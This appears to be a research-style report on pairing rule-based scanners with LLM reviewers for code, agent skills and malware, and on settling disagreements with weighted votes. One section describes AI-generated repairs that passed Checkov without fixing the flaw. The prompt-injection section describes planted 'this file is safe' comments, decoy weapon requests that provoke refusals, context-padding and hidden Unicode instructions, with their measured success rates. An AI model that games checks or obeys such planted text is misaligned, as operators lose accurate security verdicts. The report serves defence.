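This is some evidence against the layered approach that Koc and colleagues recommend, and Xiong and Zhang warn that low overlap alone doesn't show that scanners complement each other. But the human standard favours the LLM scanner, because someone who asks whether a skill warrants review will often object to its instructions or its disclosure, whereas VirusTotal mainly searches for malware. Across the registry, VirusTotal labelled 210 skills malicious and the LLM scanner labelled one. A team that dropped VirusTotal because of its 25% sensitivity would avoid many false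 alarms but might lose most of its malware reports. A proper test of the layered approach would need a sample with many confirmed malicious skills.

### Reading the surrounding project

A skill can look much less alarming once a reviewer knows what project it belongs to. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Context Matters*, using skills from several marketplaces and from GitHub. They first compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh and found little overlap in what the scanners flagged. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

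Holzbauer and colleagues then took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own LLM-based analysis had rated high risk, and gave a model part of the GitHub repository around each one. The model judged whether the skill fitted the project's documentation and code and whether the project itself looked malicious. Of 2,887 combinations of skill and repository, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the original alerts were false alarms.

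The figure is less reassuring than it looks because the second review used different criteria. A case remained suspicious only if the skill matched its repository, the repository looked suspicious, and the project was not a security tool. The figure would therefore exclude a harmful skill in a respectable-looking project. An attacker can write a convincing README, and the model received at most 200 lines of documentation and 100 lines from each of three files.

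Two researchers also inspected 18 of the repositories and judged all of them benign. Because the sample was so small, up to about 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious. Attackers do publish harmful skills. A Koi Research audit cited by Koc and colleagues found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, including some that stole credentials.

Still, the extra context cost about one cent per skill and helps a reviewer decide whether a skill's behaviour fits its stated purpose. It is weak evidence of whether the skill also does anything undocumented.

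### Which permissions does an agent need?

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested rules and an LLM on a narrower problem, giving both the same task and input. Each of its 1,187 agent configurations describes a job and lists the tools, or capabilities, that the agent may use. The task is to identify the capabilities that the job doesn't need.

The rule-based scanner combines five keyword tests, one of which compares the verbs in the job description with the level of permission that each capability grants. The LLM judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which had played no part in labelling the data. On the 1,182 configurations that both judged, the LLM had an F1 score of 0.695 for detecting unneeded capabilities, and the scanner had 0.648. Flagging every capability as unneeded would have scored 0.601 on the full set.

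The LLM did slightly better overall. It found fewer of the unneeded capabilities than the scanner did (84% versus 91%), but a larger share of its flags were right (about 59% versus about 51%). A team that automatically trimmed permissions based on either tool's flags would often remove something the agent needs.

The overall score also combines data labeled by different standards. In the configurations from SWE-agent, a coding agent, a capability counted as unneeded if the agent hadn't used it in one recorded run. Many useful tools go unused in a single run, so a sensible reviewer would often disagree with these labels. The LLM scored 0.467 there, below both the rules (0.570) and flagging everything (0.574). In InjecAgent, another source, the needed capability always came first in the list. The LLM scored 0.990, but a rule that kept the first item and flagged the rest got a perfect score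 without using the job description. For three other sources, two LLMs supplied the labels, which raises the same concern about shared mistakes as ClawHub's verdicts.

An earlier version of the results showed no advantage for the LLM because of a parsing error. The model replied on all 1,187 configurations, but the program accepted a reply only if every capability name matched the configuration exactly. Five replies failed this test. Three involved names with a double or trailing space, one corrected a spelling mistake in the original, and one shortened a name to something that could have meant either of two capabilities. The program discarded all five replies in full and recorded that the model had flagged nothing in those configurations.

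One of the five configurations was for a server with 622 capabilities, 337 of them unneeded. The lost reply for that server covered nearly 12% of all the unneeded capabilities in the dataset. After Zhao and colleagues corrected the error, the LLM's recall rose from 0.741 to 0.839 and its F1 score from 0.659 to 0.695.

Their correction treats an unreadable reply as an abstention, leaves that configuration out of the model's score, and reports how many configurations the score covers. This is fair for a benchmark, but a production pipeline still has to assess the server, either by retrying the review or by sending the configuration to a person. It should also match names more flexibly, or give each capability a number for the model to return, so that a judgement about 622 permissions isn't lost because of a stray space.

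### Infrastructure code and leaked passwords

In infrastructure as code, files describe the servers, networks and access permissions that a tool such as Terraform then creates. There is little direct evidence on how well LLMs review alerts about these files, but research on repairs shows that an alert can disappear even when the repaired file doesn't work. *TerraProbe* (2026) tested LLM-written repairs for problems found by Checkov, a rule-based scanner. The original alert disappeared in 83.3% of cases, but Terraform could produce a working plan of the changes in only 39.6%.

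Some repairs were deceptive: they satisfied the scanner without fixing the security problem. Of these, 90.0% triggered a Checkov alert that the original file had not, compared with 43.5% of genuine repairs. Such an alert therefore roughly doubles the odds that a repair is deceptive. The study recommends rerunning the full scanner, comparing Terraform's plans from before and after the repair, and reviewing the security purpose of sensitive changes. If an LLM reviewer rejects a repair that Checkov accepts, Checkov's result is therefore a poor reason to overrule the reviewer.

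Scanners for leaked passwords and access keys usually search for known formats and for strings that look random. Rahman, Wahab and Sohan (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, explain that these methods raise many false alarms because they largely ignore context. They tested LLMs on data from 818 GitHub repositories and found that further training on the task improved every model. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) reports a precision of 99.8% for a classifier built on two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. Both studies are about detecting secrets in code, not reviewing another tool's alerts.

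Bakane's (2025) master's thesis, *Agentic AI for Autonomous Risk Triage and False Positive Reduction*, comes closer to alert review. It combined fixed rules with LLM agents to triage alerts from GitLeaks (which looks for secrets), Semgrep, and a scanner for vulnerable libraries. The system reduced false positives by 35.29% across the three tools combined. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of real problems the system dismissed, because dismissing 35% of alerts at random would, on average, reduce false positives by about as much.

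When a scan flags a secret, a team can often test whether its own key still works, which is better than asking a second reviewer. Holzbauer and colleagues tested the credentials they detected in 238,180 skills and found 12 that worked. In the ClawHub data, the static analyser reported exposed secrets in 1,219 of 67,453 skills. These numbers suggest that far more strings look like secrets than give access to anything, though they don't give a false-alarm rate because the two collections differ. If a key fails the test, the team should check that the service was reachable.

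### Before choosing between two verdicts

When two tools disagree about a configuration file or a skill, the first step is to check whether they looked for the same problem in the same files. If they didn't, neither result refutes the other. For example, a ClawHub skill for controlling Roku streaming devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was rated "suspicious" because it also accepts commands through Telegram without properly disclosing this or clearly limiting who may send them. A clean malware scan wouldn't contradict that verdict. The pipeline should record "no known malware" and "poorly disclosed remote control" as separate results and show both to whoever approves the skill.

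Which files each tool reads matters just as much. Only about 10% of the skills in the ClawHub dataset include code files, so for most skills an antivirus engine has no code to examine. SkillSpector, in turn, may not receive all the bundled code. A skill can also change between two scans. Xiong and Zhang could match the exact files for only 276 of 61,990 skills, mainly because the archive had disappeared. A team can avoid this problem by storing a hash of every file each tool reads, along with the tool's version and the time of the scan.

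Labels with the same name may also mean different things. In data that Holzbauer and colleagues collected around March 2026, VirusTotal failed 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. By the end of May, Koc and colleagues counted only 7.7% as flagged. The registry had grown a great deal, and the scanner or the meaning of its labels may also have changed, but neither study explains the difference. Both studies also combine "suspicious" and "malicious" into one category, which hides the distinction that matters most to a team deciding whether to block a skill.

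Verdicts can also differ in whether they cover a single skill or a whole repository. On Skills.sh, the marketplace's scanners flagged 19% of skills, but 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Comparing a repository's verdict with the verdict on one of its skills will therefore produce some disagreements that come only from this difference in unit.

If the tools checked the same version of the same files for the same problem and still disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The team can then run the skill in a sandbox with dummy credentials and record which files it opens and where it sends data. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate evidence, though it takes too many resources to collect easily for a whole registry. The sandbox should grant the same permissions the agent will have in actual use, because a skill that behaves well without network access may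 behave differently with it.

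## Prompt injection through the files being scanned

The files that a scanner examines may come from an attacker, who can include text meant to change what the LLM reviewer does or concludes. This is called prompt injection, and it requires no access to the pipeline beyond the ability to submit a file.

### Why planted text affects a model but not a rule

A pattern rule for packages that run a script on installation will match them whatever their comments contain. An LLM, however, receives the team's instructions and the suspect file as one sequence of tokens. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, compares this to SQL injection, in which a database runs text that the programmer meant as data. Vendors train models to give the team's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency with exceptions.

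Rule-based scanners have a similar weakness, because many obey suppression comments. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) gives the example of a marker that makes Semgrep drop a finding. Anyone who can edit the file can add the marker. But it is a fixed string, so a team can search for every use of it or ignore it in code from outsiders, whereas nobody can list every English sentence that might sway a model.

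Text planted in a scanned file may be an instruction to the model or a false statement about the code. A model that follows no instructions from the file could still be misled by a false statement in it, as several models were by false assurances about bounds checks.

How much an attacker gains from planted text depends on whether the LLM can overrule the detector. Suppose 100 malicious files each match a malware signature, and text planted in them leads the LLM to judge 35 of them clean. Those 35 files get through if the LLM can overrule the detector, but none do if it can only add alerts. Using the LLM to filter alerts therefore lets attackers get past a signature detector that planted text doesn't affect.

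Prompt injection also makes each dismissal weaker evidence that an alert is false. In the earlier example, a dismissal by the reviewer divided the odds that an alert was real by 19. If planted text raises the share of real flaws the reviewer dismisses from 5% to 35%, a dismissal divides those odds by less than 3.

### Claims that the file is harmless

One documented case is eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. It posed as an add-on for a popular code checker. When installed, it sent the attacker the user's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. Koi Security, which sells a scanner for such packages, found that version 1.2.1 also contained a sentence assuring AI tools that the code was legitimate. The program never used the sentence.

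Koi Security doesn't know whether the sentence fooled any tool. Koi's own scanner raised its alert because of it. The package survived because npm left it up after the Open Source Security Foundation's package analysis identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, and because the vulnerability databases didn't extend their warning to later versions. When The Hacker News (2025) reported on the package in December 2025, it had 18,988 downloads and was still available.

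*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes similar text in malware collected by Talos, Cisco's threat research group. The earliest example is FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI tools that they needn't analyse the file and describes a harmless calculation that the script doesn't contain. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four different actors.

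The hosting company Cloudflare found a much cruder version on its own service in March 2026 while investigating scripts that tunnel users' traffic through its network. According to Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), one script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers, in several languages.

Claims of this kind also appeared in the supply-chain campaigns of 2026, in which attackers put malicious code into packages that other programs install. ESET's *GuardBreaker* cites a finding by the security company StepSecurity about a campaign that targeted Python packages. The packages contained instructions for any model reading them to disregard the malicious code and report the package as clean.

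### Provoking a refusal

A malicious file can include text that looks like a request commercial models decline, such as a request for help with weapons. If the model then refuses to analyze the file, it gives no verdict, which can help the attacker as much as a clean verdict would.

ESET, a Slovak security company, found a decoy comment in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script was designed to install a loader, a small program that brings in further malware. The comment asked for guidance on building a nuclear weapon, apparently to make an AI scanner stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The comment suggests that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences, but it isn't evidence that the trick worked. In other recent attacks, the group also checked for conventional analysis tools.

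The supply-chain campaigns used the same idea. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes its use in Hades, a campaign aimed mostly at packages for scientific computing and machine learning. Cohen, of the software security company JFrog, found it in a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages, and tested the sample on several models.

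| Model and route | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, by every route tested | Refused |
| Gemini, through its programming interface | Refused |
| Gemini, in its chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen | Identified the malware |

The refusals came from a guardrail, a separate safety filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs. In the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the filter replaced its answer. Using a more capable model behind the same filter would therefore have led to the same refusal.

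This was a single file, and vendors often adjust their filters, so the table is a poor basis for choosing a vendor. But it shows that a team has to test the exact route its pipeline uses. An engineer who pasted the file into Gemini's chatbot would have seen a correct verdict, while a pipeline calling Gemini through the API would have received none.

The rest of the file was easy to catch, and Cohen lists three signs that a scanner could detect without a model: a package supposedly containing only type definitions ran a script on installation, it executed a long disguised string, and it depended on a tool it had no reason to use. The attack works only if the pipeline records the refusal as "nothing found" and lets that result outweigh such signs.

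### More text than the model can read

Other attackers try to bury the malicious code. ESET describes an npm package whose main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script began. The attacker apparently wanted to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

The security company Trail of Bits tested a similar approach on ClawHub, the registry of agent skills. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that the company's first attempt, which only padded the file and didn't try to persuade a model of anything, got past both of the registry's checks. The registry's own scanner cut the file short and never received the malicious part, while VirusTotal's model seemed to get confused.

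Cloudflare's measurements suggest that file size can affect detection even without padding. Its researchers gave seven models 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive. The models detected nearly all of those under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes. Many of the large files were mostly ordinary library code with a few malicious lines.

Truncation explains part of this. The researchers had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits, and may have cut the malicious lines from some of them. But they report that models also missed malicious code in files that fit without shortening. A pipeline that checks only whether the model received the whole file would record those misses as valid clean verdicts.

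### How often planted text works

Fetterman gives the best figure for the kind of text real attackers use. Talos identified four malware families that try to influence AI analysis, with 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026. In its tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This overstates the success of a typical technique, and it does not measure how much real malware got past a working pipeline.

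Even so, 35% is a high rate for an attack that takes only a few lines of text. Fetterman describes the technique as low-effort but inconsistent, and the inconsistency is reassuring only if other checks remain in place for the runs where the attack succeeds.

Cloudflare added false claims to its 100 scripts that they were harmless, and made 18,400 model calls. The results varied widely between models. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the original scripts but only 67% with a moderate number of claims added. The detection rate of one of the stronger models barely changed with small numbers of claims, and rose from 67% to 76% with a thousand or more.

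Cloudflare also concludes that planted comments work best when they make up a tiny share of the file. Average detection was 67% for the unaltered scripts, 53% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than 25%. File size alone could explain much of this pattern. The same 20 comments make up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models already missed most of the large files and caught nearly all the small ones. A fair test would compare each script with and without the comments.

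Every script in the test was malicious or abusive, so the study doesn't measure false alarms. That matters because one model flagged 14 percentage points more scripts when the added comments were in Russian. If Russian comments also make it flag more harmless code, some of its apparent resistance to manipulation comes from a bias against Russian.

### Why the academic results disagree

Several academic studies have found that planted text can defeat LLM reviewers. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) had an attacking model repeatedly revise misleading comments. Each of four vulnerability detectors eventually gave a clean verdict on more than 90% of the null-pointer flaws it had originally caught. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* cites work by Sun, Oprea and Wong in which a planted false verdict reversed 55% to 99% of correct detections. The same paper reports that a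 planted safety comment made RepoAudit, an LLM-based code auditor, drop a real flaw in one of three runs.

Thornton found that misleading comments had little effect on whether models detected flaws in code. He wrote 100 short vulnerable programs and added comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. None of the eight models he tested detected significantly fewer flaws with these comments than without them. Changes in detection ranged from a 4-point drop to a 5-point gain. More elaborate deceptions, tested on 30 of the programs, worked no better.

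Thornton also counts 28 cases in which a model missed a flaw only when the misleading comments were present. These may not be successful attacks. With the standard prompt, adding the comments led the five commercial models to lose 14 detections and gain 13 others. Since Thornton ran each combination once, ordinary variation between runs could explain both numbers.

Thornton's keyword scoring may hide some real effects, however. A model that repeated a comment's assurance that there was no SQL injection could get credit for finding the vulnerability. Thornton argues that any scoring bias cancels out because he used the same keywords for both versions of a program, but only the version with misleading comments had an assurance to repeat. In an audit, one of 14 replies to the elaborate deceptions echoed a comment this way, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of one in five.

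Model strength alone doesn't explain why the results of Thornton's study and *ALIBI* differ. The detectors in *ALIBI* ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two specialised models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, all much weaker than the commercial models Thornton used. But Thornton's weakest model, which missed nearly half the flaws even without comments, wasn't significantly affected by them either.

The attacker's ability to adapt probably matters more. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru replaced the revised comments with one fixed sentence, that sentence reversed only 3% to 17% of the detections. Thornton also used fixed comments. An adaptive attacker in *ALIBI* sees the detector's explanation after each attempt and can target the reasoning behind the verdict.

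Such an attacker also gets many attempts, up to 60 for each flaw in this study. If a detector randomly cleared a flaw 5% of the time and the tries were independent, it would clear the flaw at least once in 60 tries about 95% of the time. The detectors did vary: one caught 105 of the 125 flaws in one experiment and 98 in another, with no misleading comments in either. But luck can't explain all the successes, because a single tailored comment, before any revision, succeeded 15% to 37% of the time, depending on its style. A lucky clean verdict also does little for an attacker if the detector runs again when the code is submitted.

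The tasks also differed. Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long and the flaw was visible, so a model could check a comment against the code. Whether a null pointer can occur often depends on functions in other files, and the misleading comments in *ALIBI* described code that the detector could not check.

An attacker doesn't always need to adapt, though, since the false verdicts in Sun, Oprea and Wong's study worked without any tuning. They exclude that attack from their threat model, the set of attacks their study assumes. Thornton's result is good evidence that a fixed, implausible comment seldom fools a strong model about a flaw it can see. Neither his study nor *ALIBI* tested a persistent attacker against a strong model that can open the rest of the repository, which is the case a team building a pipeline now most needs to know about.

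### Removing or isolating comments

The easiest defence is to tell the model to treat the file as untrusted data. Cohen recommends clearly marking where the file begins and ends and stating that everything inside is material for analysis. In Thornton's test, a prompt of this kind coincided with a drop in missed flaws from 14 to 4. This defence did much less against an adaptive attacker. The table shows how often Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attack succeeded against each detector.

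| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| Tell the model not to trust comments | 94% | 94% | 42% | 99% |
| Analyse the code without comments in a separate call, then reconsider with them | 50% | 0% | 50% | 96% |
| Have another model remove claims that the code can't confirm | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. The attacker could keep revising comments against the first two defences, but the researchers tested the filter only on comments written without it in mind. An attacker who knew about the filter would tailor comments to it as well, since it is also a language model reading untrusted text.

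The separate call failed on VulTrial because that system has agents debate each finding, and the later agents overturned the original verdict. Ordinary program code could prevent this by keeping every flaw found in the comment-free pass, whatever a later model concludes. Comments can't influence that pass, but the team would have to accept more false alarms, because some comments truthfully explain why code is safe.

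Sources disagree about whether to delete all comments. Cloudflare recommends deleting them and replacing variable names with neutral ones. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject deletion because comments help models find flaws. Thornton also advises against it, noting that DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when he removed comments. But DeepSeek's rate was also 89% on programs that never had comments, and Thornton found that the four-point difference wasn't statistically significant. Two of the other three models did better without comments.

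A stronger objection is that messages can also appear outside comments. The sentence in the npm package was an ordinary string assigned to a variable, so deleting comments would have left it in place. Documentation and file names can contain messages too. In an agent skill, the reviewer has to judge the written instructions themselves, so it can't remove them.

A team can reduce these problems by running the review twice, with and without comments, and keeping anything that either run flags. Thornton got 96% detection this way, at twice the cost. Two runs will usually raise more false alarms, though. If the code passes only when the comments are included, the comments are worth checking.

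### Searching for text addressed to a model

Fetterman argues that defenders can search for this kind of attack because the text has to be readable for the model to act on it. Malware authors can encrypt their code until it runs, but they can't encrypt a message to an analyst's model. When the FRUITSHELL comment spread to nine other scripts, a search for one exact phrase would have caught them all.

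Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* shows that a skill can contain instructions in Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but that some models interpret. A rule can find these characters easily because ordinary text almost never uses them, except in a few flag emoji. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), part of a series for which the company analysed 35,878 skills, also documents attempts to hide instructions from reviewers.

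Searching for meaning is much harder than searching for a phrase or a character. An attacker can reword a claim endlessly, and a model used to detect suspicious claims can be misled by one. Talos finds its samples partly by filtering for this kind of language, so its collection can't be used to measure how much those filters miss. The best-disguised text resembles an ordinary developer's note and doesn't mention AI.

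There will also be false alarms, because many repositories now contain instructions for AI coding assistants, and security projects keep examples of prompt injection as test data. Nearly all the text in agent skills is addressed to a model, so a useful rule for skills would have to distinguish instructions for doing the agent's job from instructions to a reviewer about what to conclude.

A match is still very useful, because the developer of a legitimate package has little reason to include text telling a scanner that the package is safe. Cohen and Koi Security both treat the attempt as a warning sign in itself. The pipeline can send matching files to a person without running the model on them. If no rule matches, the team learns very little, because the attacker may have used different words.

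### Refusals and partial readings

Cohen advises treating a refusal as no result and sending the file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. The same should apply to truncated files and unreadable answers. Cloudflare found that some of the stronger models returned garbled text or refusals when a file contained a thousand or more planted comments. The detection rates in its tables exclude malformed answers, so they would overstate detection for a pipeline that counted such answers as clean.

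A refusal can be easy to miss because it can arrive as a polite sentence in the explanation field, with a default value in the verdict field. The safest design accepts a clean verdict only if the answer has the right format and the pipeline's own records, rather than the model's statement, show that the model received the whole file.

If every refusal is treated as an alert, an attacker could also exhaust reviewers by submitting hundreds of harmless files that provoke refusals. Legitimate software for chemistry or weapons research may trigger refusals too. Retrying with a model that has different guardrails, perhaps one that the team runs itself, would settle many of these cases with little effort. *Sorry, I can't help with that* (Bianco, 2026) argues more generally that defenders need to be able to customise the guardrails on the models they use.

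The pipeline can split an oversized file and review every piece, but malicious logic spread over several pieces may look harmless in each. Cloudflare suggests separating custom code from library code. A team can do this safely by comparing each library file's hash with that of the published version and leaving out only exact matches, so that any altered file is still reviewed. Even a complete reading doesn't guarantee detection, as the results on large files showed.

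### Limiting what a misled reviewer can do

An AI reviewer misled by planted text can do much more damage if it can run commands, use the network or read stored credentials than if it only returns a verdict. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* cites work by Guan, Liu and Zhong showing that text in code or pull requests can redirect AI review agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review.

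Taking away every tool would make the agent less effective, because much of its advantage in Xiong and Zhang's tests came from reading and searching other files. A sensible compromise is read-only access to the repository, with no network connection and no secrets in the environment. If the team also wants an agent to run the code, the agent can do so in a separate sandbox with made-up credentials. These limits protect the team's systems, but planted text can still influence the verdict, and reading more files gives an attacker more places to plant it.

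Scanners also need to limit what a model can base its verdict on. OpenAI's Codex Security, for example, treats text in the repository as data rather than instructions and dismisses a finding only on evidence from the source code. This rules out dismissals based on a comment alone, but the model still has to judge the evidence correctly.

For malware, a simpler restriction is that the LLM can never clear a match by itself. The cost depends on what counts as a match. On ClawHub, GPT-5.5 cleared about 35% of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal had flagged. Having a person confirm each of those roughly 1,800 decisions at $15 a review would cost about $27,000, mostly for skills that are probably harmless. Applying the rule only to exact matches with known malware would cost far less and still protect the alerts there is least reason to overrule.

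Malware that no signature describes is still a risk, because the only alert would come from the LLM, and text planted in the file can prevent that alert. In such cases, signs such as an unexpected installation script, and a record of what the file does in a sandbox, are a better basis for deciding whether to approve the file than the LLM's clean verdict.

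## Writing the rule that settles a disagreement

A pipeline needs a rule for what to do with each combination of verdicts. The two simplest rules are to report an item only if both checkers flag it, and to report it if either does. Doctors choose between the same two rules when they use two tests for one disease, so much of the mathematics comes from medicine.

### Both must flag, or either may flag

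Suppose the detector finds a share r1 of the real flaws and wrongly flags a share f1 of the harmless items, and the LLM reviewer has the corresponding rates r2 and f2. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the combined rates for two tests with independent errors:

```
both must flag:   recall              = r1 × r2
                  false-positive rate = f1 × f2

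either may flag:  recall              = 1 − (1 − r1) × (1 − r2)
                  false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f1) × (1 − f2)
```

Independence here means that the LLM catches the same share of flaws whether or not the detector caught them, and wrongly flags the same share of safe code whether or not the detector flagged it.

In a hypothetical scan of 10,000 items, 100 are flawed. The detector has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, while the LLM has a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.04.

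| Outcome | Real flaws | Harmless items | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 56 | 20 | 74% |
| Detector only | 24 | 475 | 4.8% |
| LLM only | 14 | 376 | 3.6% |
| Neither | 6 | 9,029 | 0.07% |

If the rule-based check and the language model must both flag code before a person reviews it, people read only 76 reports, most of them real, but the pipeline misses 44 of the 100 flaws. If a flag from either one is enough, the pipeline misses only six flaws, but people read 965 reports, 871 of them false. At $15 a review, the second rule costs about $13,300 more and finds 38 more flaws, or about $350 for each extra flaw.

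Closing all the detector-only alerts would discard real flaws, even though the LLM has dismissed these alerts and 95% of them are false. The LLM misses 30% of real flaws, so it dismisses 24 of the 80 that the detector caught. Those 24 are hard to spot among 475 false alarms, but an alert in this group is still about five times as likely to be real as an item picked at random from the 10,000.

The LLM doesn't have to read everything under either rule. If both the detector and the LLM must flag an item, the LLM can read only the detector's 575 alerts, which is how a filter works. If a flag from either one is enough, the LLM can skip those alerts but has to read the other 9,425 items. Böttcher and colleagues point out that testing in sequence gives the same combined error rates as running both tests on everything.

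Whether it is better to require all tools to agree or to report anything that any tool flags depends heavily on the tools. In *Finding SQL Injection and Cross Site Scripting Vulnerabilities*, Algaith, Nunes and colleagues (2018) combined five scanners for PHP code and tested them on WordPress plugins with 647 known SQL injection flaws. The best scanner found 379 of these and the worst found 39, so requiring all five to agree could find at most 39. Reporting anything that any of them flagged would find at least 379. It would raise at most 204 false alarms, because these scanners rarely flagged safe code, though they missed many flaws.

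The study had to leave out every file that any of the five scanners couldn't process, and one scanner failed on 2,179 of the 4,975 files. A production pipeline can't drop those files, so its rule also has to cover files with only one verdict.

### When both make the same mistakes

The formulas fail if the two checkers tend to miss the same flaws or raise the same false alarms. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, adds a covariance term for this. For real flaws, the share that both checkers catch becomes

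```
r1 × r2 + correlation × √( r1 × (1 − r1) × r2 × (1 − r2) )
```

and the same expression with f1 and f2 gives the share of harmless items that both flag. The next table applies a modest correlation of 0.27 to the example.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared misses | Shared misses and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 56 real, 20 false | 61 real, 20 false | 61 real, 134 false |
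| Detector only | 24 real, 475 false | 19 real, 475 false | 19 real, 361 false |
| LLM only | 14 real, 376 false | 9 real, 376 false | 9 real, 262 false |
| Neither | 6 missed | 11 missed | 11 missed |

Shared misses mainly hurt a team that relies on each checker to catch what the other overlooks. The LLM finds nine of the detector's 20 misses instead of 14, so the number of flaws that neither checker reports rises from six to 11. If a team trusts items that both checkers flag, shared false alarms hurt it because the share of those items that are real falls from 74% to 31%.

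Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe a stool test for bowel cancer that caught nine of ten cancers. If a second round had made independent errors, the two together would have caught 99%. They caught 90% because the second round missed the same cancer, though ten cases are too few to measure the effect.

The correlation of 0.27 comes from detectors of AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two of them on 1.77 million web pages known to be human-written. Both wrongly flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected from independent errors. Their false alarms were therefore independent, but their misses on AI-written text had a correlation of 0.27 in one collection and 0.18 in another. The researchers left a third detector, from the same developer as one of the other two,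 out of their calculation because it failed the test on AI-written text.

A team can run this check on its own tools, but it has to check items it knows to be real separately from items it knows to be harmless. In the example, the detector flags 575 items and the LLM flags 466. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 27 items, but the actual overlap is 76, even though the tools' errors are fully independent. The overlap is larger because both tools are often right.

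There is little evidence on how much the errors of detectors and LLMs overlap. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that LLM-based tools and conventional analysers share two main causes of false alarms, one of which is losing track of context between functions. Shared causes make shared false alarms likely, but they don't prove that the tools flag the same lines. By contrast, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that its five LLMs seldom raised the same false alarms. In one comparison, only one of 37 false alarms came from more than one model. The study couldn't compare missed attacks in the same way, because a model that overlooks an attack produces nothing to compare.

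Even a good measurement of the overlap doesn't show which items are affected. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested detectors for cases where models agree on a wrong answer. On three of its five datasets, the detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. For now, a team can only have people check a sample of the items its tools agree on.

### Weighted votes

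A majority vote counts every checker equally. On ClawHub, it would have missed more than half of the skills that people wanted reviewed. A better method weights each result by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the result occurs on real flaws than on harmless items.

```
ratio for a flag = r / f
ratio for a pass = (1 − r) / (1 − f)

odds of a real flaw = odds at the base rate × detector's ratio × LLM's ratio
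```

In the example, a flag from the detector multiplies the odds by 16, and a flag from the LLM multiplies them by 17.5. A pass from the detector multiplies them by 0.21, and a pass from the LLM multiplies them by 0.31. A detector-only alert starts at odds of 1 to 99 and ends at 5 to 99, which gives the 4.8% in the first table. Multiplying the ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so each result works like a vote with a fixed weight.

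The team then reads every item for which the expected loss exceeds the cost of a review. With the break-even formula and a $15 review, the cheapest rule for the example depends on what a missed flaw costs:

| Loss from a missed flaw | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|
| Under $20 | Read nothing |
| $20 to $310 | Read what both flag |
| $310 to $420 | Read everything the detector flags |
| $420 to $22,600 | Read what either flags |
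| Over $22,600 | Read every item |

Following the LLM alone is never the best choice here, because the flaws that only it reports are slightly less likely to be real than those that only the detector reports. For almost any flaw serious enough to be called a vulnerability, the best choice in the table is to review everything that either checker flags.

With three checkers there are 256 possible rules, and the best ones often give the checkers different weight. Böttcher and colleagues work through three rapid tests for Covid-19, one of which almost never gave a false positive. One efficient rule accepted a positive result from that test alone, but required the other two to both be positive. A security pipeline can likewise accept an exact malware match without agreement from the other checkers.

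A weighted vote requires each tool's recall and false-positive rate, the base rate, and some measure of shared errors, all for each type of flaw. In Xiong and Zhang's test, the LLM's dismissal was strong evidence on command injection but almost no evidence on weak hashing, so a single weight for the LLM would have been wrong for both. Recall is the hardest number to get because measuring it requires a set of flaws identified without using either tool.

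When an LLM filters a detector's alerts, the team doesn't have to assume that the two make errors independently. *Trusting the Tool* notes that triage systems put the detector's result in the model's prompt as evidence, so the LLM's verdict isn't a separate vote. The team can measure how often the LLM dismisses real and false alerts from that detector and use those rates directly, because they already include any errors the two share.

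Fanshawe and colleagues also describe fitting a statistical model, such as logistic regression, to past results. This usually requires running both tests on every case. A pipeline that sends the LLM only the detector's alerts has no data on how the LLM judges items the detector didn't flag, so it would also have to send the LLM a random sample of those items.

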